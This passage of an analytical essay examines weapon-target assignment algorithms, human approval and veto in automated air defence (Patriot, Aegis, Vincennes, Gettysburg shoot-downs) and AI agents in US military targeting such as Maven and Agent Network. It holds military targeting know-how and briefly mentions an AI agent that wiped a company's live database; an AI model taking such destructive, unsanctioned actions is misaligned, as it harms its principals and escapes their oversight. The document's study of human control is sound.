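|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 4.27 | **1.07** | 100% |
| 2–1 | **2.10** | 1.14 | 30% |
| 1–2 | 3.36 | 3.07 | 9% |
| 0–3 | 10.11 | 10.02 | 3% |

With the frigate valued at 10 and the supply ship at 4, the software assigns two interceptors to the frigate and one to the supply ship. If the supply ship's value falls below 0.9, the software sends all three to the frigate and leaves the supply ship undefended. A third interceptor lowers the frigate's chance of being lost from 9 to 2.7 per cent, which saves 0.63 points. Using that interceptor to defend the supply ship would save 70 per cent of the supply ship's value, which is less than 0.63 points when that value is below 0.9.

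The example matches a special case, with one attacker per object, of the infrastructure protection model in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026). When several missiles approach the same ship, the standard formula can overstate the expected loss because it adds up losses missile by missile. If two missiles approach the frigate and one interceptor is assigned to each, the formula gives an expected loss of 3 + 3 = 6. But the frigate can be lost only once, and the chance that at least one missile gets through is 51 per cent, so the correct figure is 5.1. Norkin's model avoids this error by assigning the value to the ship rather than to each missile.

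### Solving larger cases

Software can try all four splits in the example, but 20 different launchers and 20 targets allow about 10²⁶ assignments if each launcher fires once. The problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. It is hard partly because an interceptor's benefit depends on which others are flying towards the same missile.

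Practical systems often simplify the problem by scoring each interceptor-target pair separately, according to *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which proposes using a large language model for the assignment. This can produce a poor assignment if the scores ignore the other interceptors. In the example, each interceptor on its own would save 7 points at the frigate and 2.8 at the supply ship, so all three would go to the frigate, and the expected loss would be 4.27 instead of 2.10.

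A better shortcut is to assign one weapon at a time and recalculate after each step. The first interceptor goes to the frigate. The second would save 2.1 points at the frigate or 2.8 at the supply ship, so it goes to the supply ship. The third would save 2.1 at the frigate or 0.84 at the supply ship, so it goes to the frigate, which gives the 2–1 split. This "marginal return" method always finds the best plan when the interceptors are identical, but it can miss the best plan when they differ. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) adapts the method to a group of cooperating agents with limited communication. Other shortcuts, such as genetic algorithms, start from many candidate plans and repeatedly vary and combine the best ones. They usually don't guarantee how close the result is to the best plan.

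Exact methods have become much faster. Pytlak and colleagues report that solving the formula in its original form takes at least several tens of minutes for 200 weapons and 200 targets. The faster methods work with "patterns", each a set of weapons for one target. With 200 weapons there are far too many patterns to list, so the software starts with a few promising ones and adds another only when it calculates that this could lower the expected loss. If the result contains fractions, such as half of one pattern and half of another, the software splits the problem into cases and solves those.

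Pytlak and colleagues used a version of this method, developed by Dimitris Bertsimas and a colleague, to solve a 200-by-200 problem in about a tenth of a second on a desktop computer. A problem with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets took about three minutes. Some smaller problems took longer, and raising the number of weapons from 5,000 to 7,500 against 5,000 targets increased the time from 22 seconds to more than 19 minutes. A single ship or harbour faces far smaller problems than these, so the calculation itself will rarely delay the command to fire.

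Time matters more if the defender can fire, check the result and fire again, a tactic called shoot-look-shoot. In the example, the ships could fire one interceptor at each missile and keep the third for a missile that survives, giving priority to the frigate. This reduces the expected loss from 2.10 to 1.51, and in 49 per cent of cases the third interceptor is not fired. An exact plan for many rounds would have to cover every combination of surviving targets, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional target. Pytlak and colleagues instead plan all the remaining rounds, carry out only the next one, check the result and plan again.

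In a simulation of 400 weapons against 400 targets over three rounds, checking which targets had survived each round let the defender aim later shots at the most valuable ones. This roughly halved the expected value of the surviving targets, although about 40 survived either way. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, checking made practically no difference. The simulation assumes that no new targets appear after the first round and that the defender recognises every kill correctly. A frigate facing low-flying missiles may not have time for a second round.

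### Where the values come from

The solver can compare plans, but someone has to tell it how much each ship is worth. Suppose the frigate carries 200 people and the supply ship 80. If the ships are valued by the number of people on board, the frigate scores 10 and the supply ship 4, and the supply ship gets an interceptor. But suppose the frigate would cost 1 billion euros to replace and the supply ship 80 million. If the ships are valued by replacement cost, the scores are 10 and 0.8, and the same software leaves the 80 people on the supply ship undefended. This can happen without anyone deciding to abandon them. An analyst might have chosen replacement cost years earlier because the figures were easy to find.

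In many systems, other software calculates the values. Pytlak and colleagues describe a threat assessment that classifies an object as a drone, a fighter or a missile and infers its intent from its distance, history and trajectory. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* uses separate numbers for a target's threat level and its relevance to the mission, for example its distance from a defended asset. The designers of these models decide how quickly a target's value should rise as it approaches. That choice may determine which ship gets the last interceptor, and the commander who orders "defend the harbour" may never see the numbers.

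The choice of objective is just as important. According to *Distributed Marginal Return*, some versions of the problem maximise the number of targets destroyed, while others protect the defender's own assets or save costs. The standard formula has no term for the harm that a weapon does, so an additional interceptor can only lower the expected loss or leave it unchanged. If the software misidentifies an airliner as an attacker, the airliner enters the formula as another threat with a value, and nothing in the formula stops the solver from assigning a weapon to it. The designers have to add a safeguard, such as a rule that sets x to zero until somebody has identified the aircraft.

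Pytlak and colleagues note that when weapons are short, the method's solver concentrates on the most valuable targets and leaves alone those it rates as less dangerous. This may well be the right decision, and a human officer might make it too. But the officer would know that the supply ship had no defence, while a commander who sees only the finished assignment might not notice.

### What a commander could see and change

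Ranked alternatives would help most in this case. When the supply ship is worth 0.8, the best plan has an expected loss of 1.07 and the second-best 1.14. The software scores them almost equally, but the supply ship is certain to be lost under the best plan and has a 70 per cent chance of survival under the second-best. A commander who sees both would probably choose the second-best. Solvers normally return only the best plan, but a designer can exclude that plan and run the calculation again, which takes little time for problems of this size.

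A sensitivity display would show how far each number could change without changing the plan. In the original example, the 2–1 split remains best for any supply ship value between 0.9 and 10, so a dispute over whether the ship is worth 4 or 6 doesn't affect the plan. A warning should appear when a value is close to either limit.

The display could also show how much expected losses rise when weapons are kept in reserve. Norkin proposes solving the problem repeatedly with different limits on the cost of the weapons used, which produces a list of the best compromises between cost and expected losses. For the two ships, firing one, two or three interceptors leaves expected losses of 7, 4.2 and 2.1. The commander can then decide whether reducing expected losses by another 2.1 is worth using the last interceptor. Some formulations don't allow this choice. The one that Pytlak and colleagues use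 for their tests assigns every available weapon, and they suggest adding the cost of weapons to the formula to save ammunition.

A hard constraint gives the commander more direct control than a value does. Norkin adds an upper limit on the probability that a particular threat gets through. If the commander limits the supply ship's risk to 30 per cent, the ship gets at least one interceptor however little it is worth. If the commander limits the risk to 10 per cent for each ship, the force needs four interceptors. With only three, no plan meets both limits, and the software has to report this and prompt the user to choose which limit to relax. This usefully returns the decision to a person, provided there is time to make it.

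When values are hard to estimate, Norkin suggests maximising the probability of stopping every attacker. Both 2–1 and 1–2 give a 64 per cent chance of saving both ships, while 3–0 gives none. This method therefore assigns the supply ship at least one interceptor, but it does not determine which ship should get the additional one. It also treats losing one ship as no better than losing both, which is a value judgement too.

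How easily a commander can add a constraint depends partly on the algorithm. Pytlak and colleagues found Bertsimas's method fastest, but they consider it far harder to extend with new constraints than a slower method that approximates the formula with straight lines. With 500 weapons and 1,000 targets, Bertsimas's method took about 0.4 seconds and the slower one about 1.9 seconds. The slower method may still be the better choice for a system that people are supposed to control.

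### When the probabilities are wrong

The 0.7 in the example might come from test firings against older missiles in good weather. Suppose the true figure against a new missile is 0.3. The software still chooses 2–1 and predicts a loss of 2.10, but the true expected loss is 7.70. The best plan would be 3–0, with an expected loss of 7.43. The error therefore makes the assignment only slightly worse, but it badly misleads the commander, who might have turned the ships away or asked for help if the display had shown 7.70.

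The software can also leave more ships undefended when its weapons are less effective. With ship values of 10 and 4, it leaves the supply ship undefended if the estimate of weapon effectiveness is below about 0.37. An engineer who lowers the estimate out of caution may not expect this.

Uncertainty about the attack itself is easier to include. Norkin lists several possible attack plans, gives each a probability and minimises the average loss across them. The defence then doesn't depend on a single guess about which ship each missile will strike, but someone still has to think of the right attack plans.

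Errors that affect all the interceptors together are more dangerous, because the formula assumes that interceptors fail independently. Suppose the attacking missiles carry a decoy that has a 30 per cent chance of fooling every interceptor and otherwise fools none. A second interceptor then gives the frigate no extra protection, and the 2–1 split has an expected loss of 4.2, twice what the software calculates. If the supply ship is worth only 0.8, the software sends all three interceptors to the frigate and leaves the supply ship undefended, even though the frigate is no safer with three than with one.

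## What control is left once the commands run automatically?

Once the software has assigned an interceptor to an approaching missile, the remaining commands can run automatically. The launcher turns, the interceptor takes off and a radar follows both until they meet. People may still be able to approve, stop or change parts of this sequence. Their control depends on where the software pauses, how long they can still recall the weapon, whether the radio link works and how many seconds are left.

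### The execution loop

Software that only issued commands would not notice when one of them failed. Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, therefore divide execution into four functions. They designed them for NATO software agents that fight malware, but a weapon system needs the same ones:

1. Issue the planned commands in order.
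2. Monitor execution by recording whether each action is done, not done or wrongly done.
3. Monitor effects by checking what has changed in the surroundings and whether the change is satisfactory.
4. Adjust by changing how the system carries out the actions, or by changing the plan.

On a frigate, execution monitoring would detect a jammed launcher, and effects monitoring would detect an interceptor that flew normally but missed. In either case, the software could fire again, use another launcher or abort the attack.

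Neither check necessarily reveals a mistaken target. Suppose the software has misidentified an airliner as a missile. The interceptor launches correctly and hits the airliner, which disappears from the radar. If the designers defined success as the target disappearing, the software records a success and moves on to the next contact.

It may also be unclear which adjustments a commander's approval covers. If a commander has approved firing one interceptor and it misses, firing a second at the same missile probably needs no new permission. But if the software uses the interceptor that was protecting the supply ship, it has changed the plan. Someone has to specify in advance which changes need a new approval. Otherwise, many small adjustments could add up to a plan the commander would have rejected.

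### Approval, veto and recall

A person can intervene when the system classifies a contact as hostile, when it assigns a weapon, just before launch, while the weapon is in flight, or before a repeat shot. The usual terms for human control describe what happens if the person does nothing.

| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Pre-authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person decides | Before each critical action | While the system acts | Before any target appears |
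| If nobody responds | The system holds fire | The system fires | The system fires once the conditions hold |
| Main danger | Approval comes too late, or without a real check | The veto comes too late | The conditions fit a case nobody expected |
| If the link fails | No new attacks | The veto is lost | The system continues under the old conditions |

Many systems combine pre-authorisation with supervision, so that a captain sets the conditions and an operator watches and can interrupt. The American definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons*, is close to the Red Cross one but expressly includes systems that an operator can override. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that used supervised defences of this kind against attacks too fast for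 a person to respond to.

A veto is useful only while the action is still reversible. An operator can cancel a radar sweep at any time and call back a reconnaissance drone until it runs out of power. Weapons vary much more in how reversible they are. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to aim it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and may be impossible to recall.

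With the Harpy, the last human decision may come hours before the strike. In that time, friendly troops could capture the radar and start using it, which the person who launched the weapon could not have known. That person also decided only that attacking radars in the area was acceptable, without knowing whether a particular one stood beside a school.

Even when nobody can recall a weapon, people can limit the damage by not launching another. Scharre points out that a faulty Harpy can hit only one wrong target, whereas an autonomous drone with several missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. A person who approves each shot has a chance to notice the first mistake before the second. Scharre also argues that many copies of a system can fail in the same way at once, which people rarely do.

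### When the link fails

A veto requires a working connection, which is hard to guarantee against an enemy who jams radios. In the interview with Ethics and Armed Forces, Rieks gave this as a reason to keep a pilot in the Future Combat Air System, since the pilot can decide on the spot. The pilot still needs a link to the drones, but a shorter one.

Suppose an armed drone over the convoy loses contact at 08:00. It could fly home, circle until contact returns, or keep filming without firing. It could also attack targets that someone had already approved, or choose new ones. If the drone needs approval for each shot, it stops attacking by default. But if a supervisor only has a veto, it keeps attacking, because the software receives nothing whether the supervisor has no objection or the objection was lost.

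Designers can change this default by having headquarters send a regular signal and letting the drone fire only while it receives the signal. But an enemy could then disarm the drone by jamming the signal. The 2012 first edition of the American directive on autonomy in weapons took an intermediate position. If semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms lost contact, they could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

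Theron and colleagues' software agents, which may also be cut off from their operators, can move elsewhere, switch to a fail-safe mode or, as a last resort, destroy themselves. "Fail-safe" is harder to define for a weapon. Holding fire protects a driver whom the drone might have mistaken for an attacker, but it may get the people in the convoy killed. On a frigate under attack, holding fire could mean losing the ship.

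### How much time a frigate has

A short calculation shows how far the frigate in Koch's example needs its automatic mode. The low-flying missiles stay hidden behind the curve of the earth until they are close. The distance at which a ship's radar can first see one is approximately

d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres, h₁ is the height of the radar in metres and h₂ is the height of the missile. The factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves in a normal atmosphere. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, d is about 27.6 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, covers this distance in 92 seconds. At 850 metres per second it takes 33 seconds.

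The crew can't use all of this time to decide. Suppose they want to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, the interceptor averages 900 metres per second, and tracking and identification take 10 seconds.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first sight to impact | 92 s | 33 s |
| From first sight until it is 5 km away | 75 s | 27 s |
| Latest launch of the interceptor, after first sight | 70 s | 21 s |
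| Time left for a human decision | 60 s | 11 s |
| Time left if a second shot should remain possible | 48 s | none |

The last row assumes that the crew needs 3 seconds to check whether the first interceptor hit. Against the faster missile, the first interceptor would have to launch about 5 seconds after the missile appears, before the crew had identified it.

These figures support Koch's argument when missiles are fast or attacks are large. If four fast missiles appear together, an officer who must approve each shot has less than 3 seconds per missile. But the case for full automation is weaker against a single slower missile, because 60 seconds is enough for a trained crew to check a few facts and approve or refuse the shot.

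Real conditions may be worse. In 20 live-fire exercises described by CIMSEC, an American forum on naval affairs, the distance at which an Aegis ship's radar began to track a target varied as much as three- to fourfold with the environment. If the frigate in the example starts tracking at 14 kilometres, it has no time left for a decision about the faster missile. A taller mast that put the radar at 30 metres would gain only about 5 seconds against that missile. A sufficiently powerful radar on a drone at 1,000 metres could detect it from about 140 kilometres, or 164 seconds before impact. Networked sensors, which Koch wants for speed, could therefore also provide time for human approval.

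Koch wants operators to have a veto, but they may have less time to use it than they would have to approve a shot. In the example, an automatic system would fire at the slower missile after 10 seconds, and the interceptor would reach it about 20 seconds later, so the supervisor would have about 20 seconds to abort the shot. An officer who had to approve the shot could take up to 60 seconds. The system could wait before firing to give the supervisor more time, but a long wait would leave no time for the second shot.

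The main decision left to Koch's commander is therefore whether to switch the automatic mode on. Leaving it off in a crowded harbour prevents many possible accidents, but the commander is choosing a place and a period, not a target. When switching the mode on, the commander doesn't know which aircraft will pass or whether their transponders will work. The original judgement may also fit the situation less well the longer the mode stays on.

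Other people decide even earlier, when they design the system and set its parameters. *DoD's Autonomy in weapon systems (2023)* requires senior officials to approve certain new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. These officials have months to examine a system, but they know even less than the captain about the conditions on a particular night at sea.

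### Setting conditions on an Aegis ship

A captain can specify which contacts the system may handle automatically, a middle option between switching everything on and approving every shot. The best-known example is Aegis, the air defence system of American cruisers and destroyers, which entered service in 1983. *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) explains that such systems became necessary once radars guided the missiles. People could no longer manage the process from detection to engagement by hand, because only computers could calculate the constant corrections.

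Public accounts of Aegis call the captain's conditions "doctrine statements", which are roughly if-then rules. The "if" part lists features of a contact, such as its speed, height, distance, direction and response to identification signals. The "then" part sets the system's action, which may be to alert an operator, recommend an attack or fire.

A US Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes the general function without mentioning Aegis. Sailors enter doctrine into the combat system by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats and the tactical environment. The specification also calls for manuals that explain what the system can do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation, partly to help crews develop their ship's doctrine.

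The actual settings are secret, but an invented rule shows how they work: *if a contact comes from the west, below 100 metres, faster than 250 metres per second, within 25 kilometres and without a friendly identification code, then fire.* The rule excludes an airliner at 4,000 metres and a slow helicopter. But a friendly jet that returns low and fast from the west with a broken transponder meets every condition. The captain could protect it by closing that sector to automatic fire while aircraft return, or by changing "then fire" to "then alert the operator".

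A captain also has to tell the crew how to use these settings. *Battle Orders*, a US Navy training presentation for commanding officers, recommends putting engagement criteria and planned responses in written orders to prepare for a sudden change from calm to combat. It also asks how much freedom the captain will give the watch officer to release weapons. The written orders should agree with the doctrine statements, because an active rule to fire will make the system fire even if the orders require the watch officer to wait for the captain.

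This kind of control is more precise than a single switch, and officers can review the rules calmly before a mission. Its weakness is that a rule covers every contact with the same features. A narrower rule protects more friendly aircraft but may exclude a real missile that approaches from an unexpected direction.

### Patriot's two modes

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes both in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the system can't fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

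Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would have been in the way there. Patriot operates much lower, among airliners and returning jets. According to Hawley, the mode was mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators could influence an engagement. When Patriot entered service in 1984, crews had instructions not to use the automatic mode.

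That changed in the Gulf War of 1991. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which fly too fast for people to direct every step. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shoot-downs, and the Army came to trust the system. Hawley warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, but considers automation necessary against many ballistic missiles at once and does not oppose it in general.

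### The shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The system otherwise did what the Army wanted. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defence secretary, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

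At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that attacks radars, was flying straight towards it. The system sent an identification signal and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

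The British inquiry found a long list of contributing causes:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so a descending Tornado could match them.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not indicate.
- The battery lacked the codes for an additional, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.
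- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace.
- Procedures for returning aircraft did not take the position of the Patriot batteries into account.
- The crew's training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they had followed the rules of engagement, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports that the American investigation also concluded that they had.

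The published accounts differ on the human role. Scharre writes that the battery was in a semi-automatic mode and that the operator authorised the shot. The Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic", and Hawley traces both accidents to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode. According to the British inquiry, the crew decided to fire and launched the missile, which is closer to Scharre's account. The inquiry also calls the battery "autonomous", but uses the word to mean that it was working apart from its headquarters.

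If Scharre is right, a human in the loop approved the attack on the Tornado. The approval added little protection because the crew relied on the same symbol and missing reply as the machine. A link to headquarters or the missing codes might have given the crew an independent reason to doubt the symbol. Scharre and Hawley describe automation bias, which researchers have also studied in laboratories. Hawley argues that with a poorly trained crew, such a system is in effect fully automated.

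After this accident, commanders put the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which was supposed to give people a chance to check again before firing. On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

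There was no ballistic missile to hit. Hawley believes the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 nearby. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. *NBC News' Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* gives a somewhat different summary of the official findings, in which two Patriot batteries misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and soldiers violated launch procedures. The summary did not explain the misidentification.

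In Hawley's account, people had deliberately added an approval step, but they attached it to the state of the launcher instead of to the decision to attack. As a result, the system fired on a command that the officer had meant only as an order to prepare. A separate confirmation for each target would have distinguished preparing from firing. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the shot after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the evidence looked clearer afterwards and the crews had followed their training.

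Part of the problem was that friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would still produce about four false alarms along with the nine real ones. Almost a third of all alarms would then be false. Two of Patriot's 11 actual engagements were against allied aircraft. An operator who knows this has good reason to question an alarm even if the system is very accurate.

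### What changed afterwards

In response to the second shoot-down, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required Air Force approval for every engagement. Hawley notes that approval often takes too long against a ballistic missile, so the decision effectively removed Patriot from the war. Fortunately, no more missiles came. The restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

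The Defense Science Board recommended better identification equipment, better connections between air defence systems and more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry wanted every aircraft to test its identification system with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every type of failure. These measures would help an automatic system as much as they would help a human operator.

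According to Hawley, the Army increased oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and operators often moved to other jobs before they became experts. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

### When people misread a correct display

Human control can also fail when the machine has the right information, as it did aboard the USS *Vincennes*. On 3 July 1988 this American Aegis cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and sent several radio warnings but got no answer. About seven minutes after take-off, the cruiser's captain authorised the attack, and the ship fired two missiles, killing all 290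 people on the airliner.

The ship's recordings showed that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship. One operator had also associated it with a military code, which may have come from another aircraft at the airport. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed and blamed stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of data. The displays did not help, because the large screens did not show the aircraft's altitude.

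The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the possible threat and deciding to fire, more than three times as long as the Patriot crew had with the Tornado. The extra time did not prevent the mistake, perhaps because the captain was also directing a gun battle and relying on incorrect reports.

An automatic rule that required a descending aircraft might have done better, because the airliner would not have met that condition. But a rule that relied on the crew's label, "F-14", would have repeated their error. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines this case alongside the Patriot shoot-downs. Approval failed in the Patriot cases because the crew relied too much on a wrong classification, and on the *Vincennes* because the crew overlooked correct data.

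Human checks do sometimes work. Scharre describes how a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles in September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, since sunlight on clouds had caused the alarm. Petrov had a reason for doubt that did not come from the screen, and the Patriot crew largely lacked one. Such successes probably receive less attention than accidents, so we can't judge from a few famous failures how often human approval prevents a mistake.

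Moving some decisions to an earlier stage can also help. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, concluded that a human decision before each shot will not eliminate the risk to civilians, because people also misidentify targets. It found that NATO-led forces in Afghanistan had more success after 2009, when they handled some critical tasks during planning and left operators fewer decisions to make under pressure. People still did the firing, with the earlier work to support them.

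### Recent cases

Automatic modes remain in use. *ARI's Hands on the Trigger (2026)*, from an American AI policy group, lists Aegis, Patriot and the Phalanx ship gun among systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a human pulling the trigger for each shot. It recommends that developers have such systems certified before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress can examine the design choices.

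Friendly fire also remains a problem, although it often has little to do with automatic modes. On 4 December 2026, an American fighter shot down a US F-16 near Iran (Gordon, 2026, *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*). The pilot ejected, and the military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" (Phillips, 2026, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*). So far this is evidence of misidentification rather than an automation failure.

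The US Navy has documented an earlier case in much more detail. In December 2025 it published a 152-page investigation of the USS *Gettysburg*, an Aegis cruiser that had shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea a year before and narrowly missed another as the jets returned to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat centre and did not know that the identification system had malfunctioned. The jets appeared on screen as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have indicated that they were friendly.

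Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reports, but added that people at several levels could have prevented it. Janes quotes the Navy as also saying that the ship had trained too little with the rest of the carrier group and that the crew lacked "forceful backup", meaning that nobody objected firmly enough. The crew of the downed jet survived.

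The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that commanders recognised the danger too late to use the code word. The *Gettysburg* fired both missiles within about a minute.

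## How far have armed forces gone in using AI agents between plan and strike?

Aegis and Patriot turn a decision to defend a ship or an area into commands by following rules that people wrote in advance. AI agents could handle far more varied decisions. An agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps and operates other software to do it. Between plan and strike, an agent might only propose targets and weapons. It might also prepare the orders and send them to the right units, or even execute them itself.

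As of December 2026, American forces use AI on a large scale to propose targets and weapons, and to a lesser extent to prepare and route orders. On the US Army's computer networks, agents have begun to carry out tasks themselves, and people check their work.

### The Maven Smart System

The software company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, an attack with Maven proceeds roughly like this:

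1. Image recognition models search satellite and drone footage and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts can check these labels.
2. A user selects a target.
3. An algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons for the strike and ranks them. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user orders the strike in the same program.
5. The user watches the effects through drones or other sensors.

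Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

Maven therefore makes proposals and handles some of the routing after a user orders a strike. It only partly fits Koch's definition of a volitive engine, because each order covers one target and one strike. The user decides much less at a time than a commander who orders the defence of a harbour, and the automatic part of the chain is short.

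Maven later gained language models that let officers ask it questions in ordinary language. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The first was Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

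Maven kept growing despite the dispute. Its users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that by March the military was using it in every combatant command (its regional and functional headquarters). Training has had to catch up, and in the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, instructors describe plans for an eight-hour course for operators.

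In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, according to Stanley, 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Tom's Hardware reports that the head of the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the military said Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour.

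Maven can already propose targets much faster than the forces using it can strike them. If 20 people split 1,000 recommendations an hour equally, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. These figures don't measure how many recommendations were right.

The Pentagon's larger aim is to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services and allies, and it requested $2.3 billion in the 2027 budget for Maven and a related system to help do this. But as CSIS notes, congressional auditors found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the effort.

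### From "kill chain execution" to options

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth on 9 January. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Taken literally, the project's stated scope covers nearly everything a volitive engine does.

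The Department of War described Agent Network more narrowly at its launch in June. In the press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". They add that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The regional commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners in the project, and Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company, supply technology.

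The two descriptions may be compatible. The first version might only propose options, with later versions doing more, or "execution" might mean helping the people who carry out the plan. The release does not mention the step between selecting and striking. Software that does neither could still write the orders and send them to the right units as soon as a commander has chosen an option.

"Select" is also ambiguous. If the agents scan 500 vehicles and present five as possible targets, the commander still selects the target in the usual military sense, but the software has already excluded the other 495. If the most important vehicle is among those, the commander may never learn of it.

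Outside experts disagree about how much such agents can do. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that a language model can do only limited computation for each word it produces, so it must fail on tasks that need more. This objection is weaker for agents than for a model working alone, because an agent can pass a hard calculation, such as a weapon assignment, to a conventional solver. Illia Pashkov, who runs a company and a newsletter in the field, has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He worries more about a confident agent that nobody supervises or records, and mentions one that wiped a company's live database.

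Supervising agents may be difficult at the Pentagon's scale. A defence intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that many offices are building their own agents, that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge, and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Air Force still needs new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with agents.

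Hegseth's memo makes the problem harder by requiring that forces be able to use the latest models within 30 days of public release. If the model changes every few months, test results for the old one may not apply to the new one. The memo requires metrics for deployment speed, use and effect on the mission, but its unclassified text includes none for mistaken targets.

### How good are the machine's plans?

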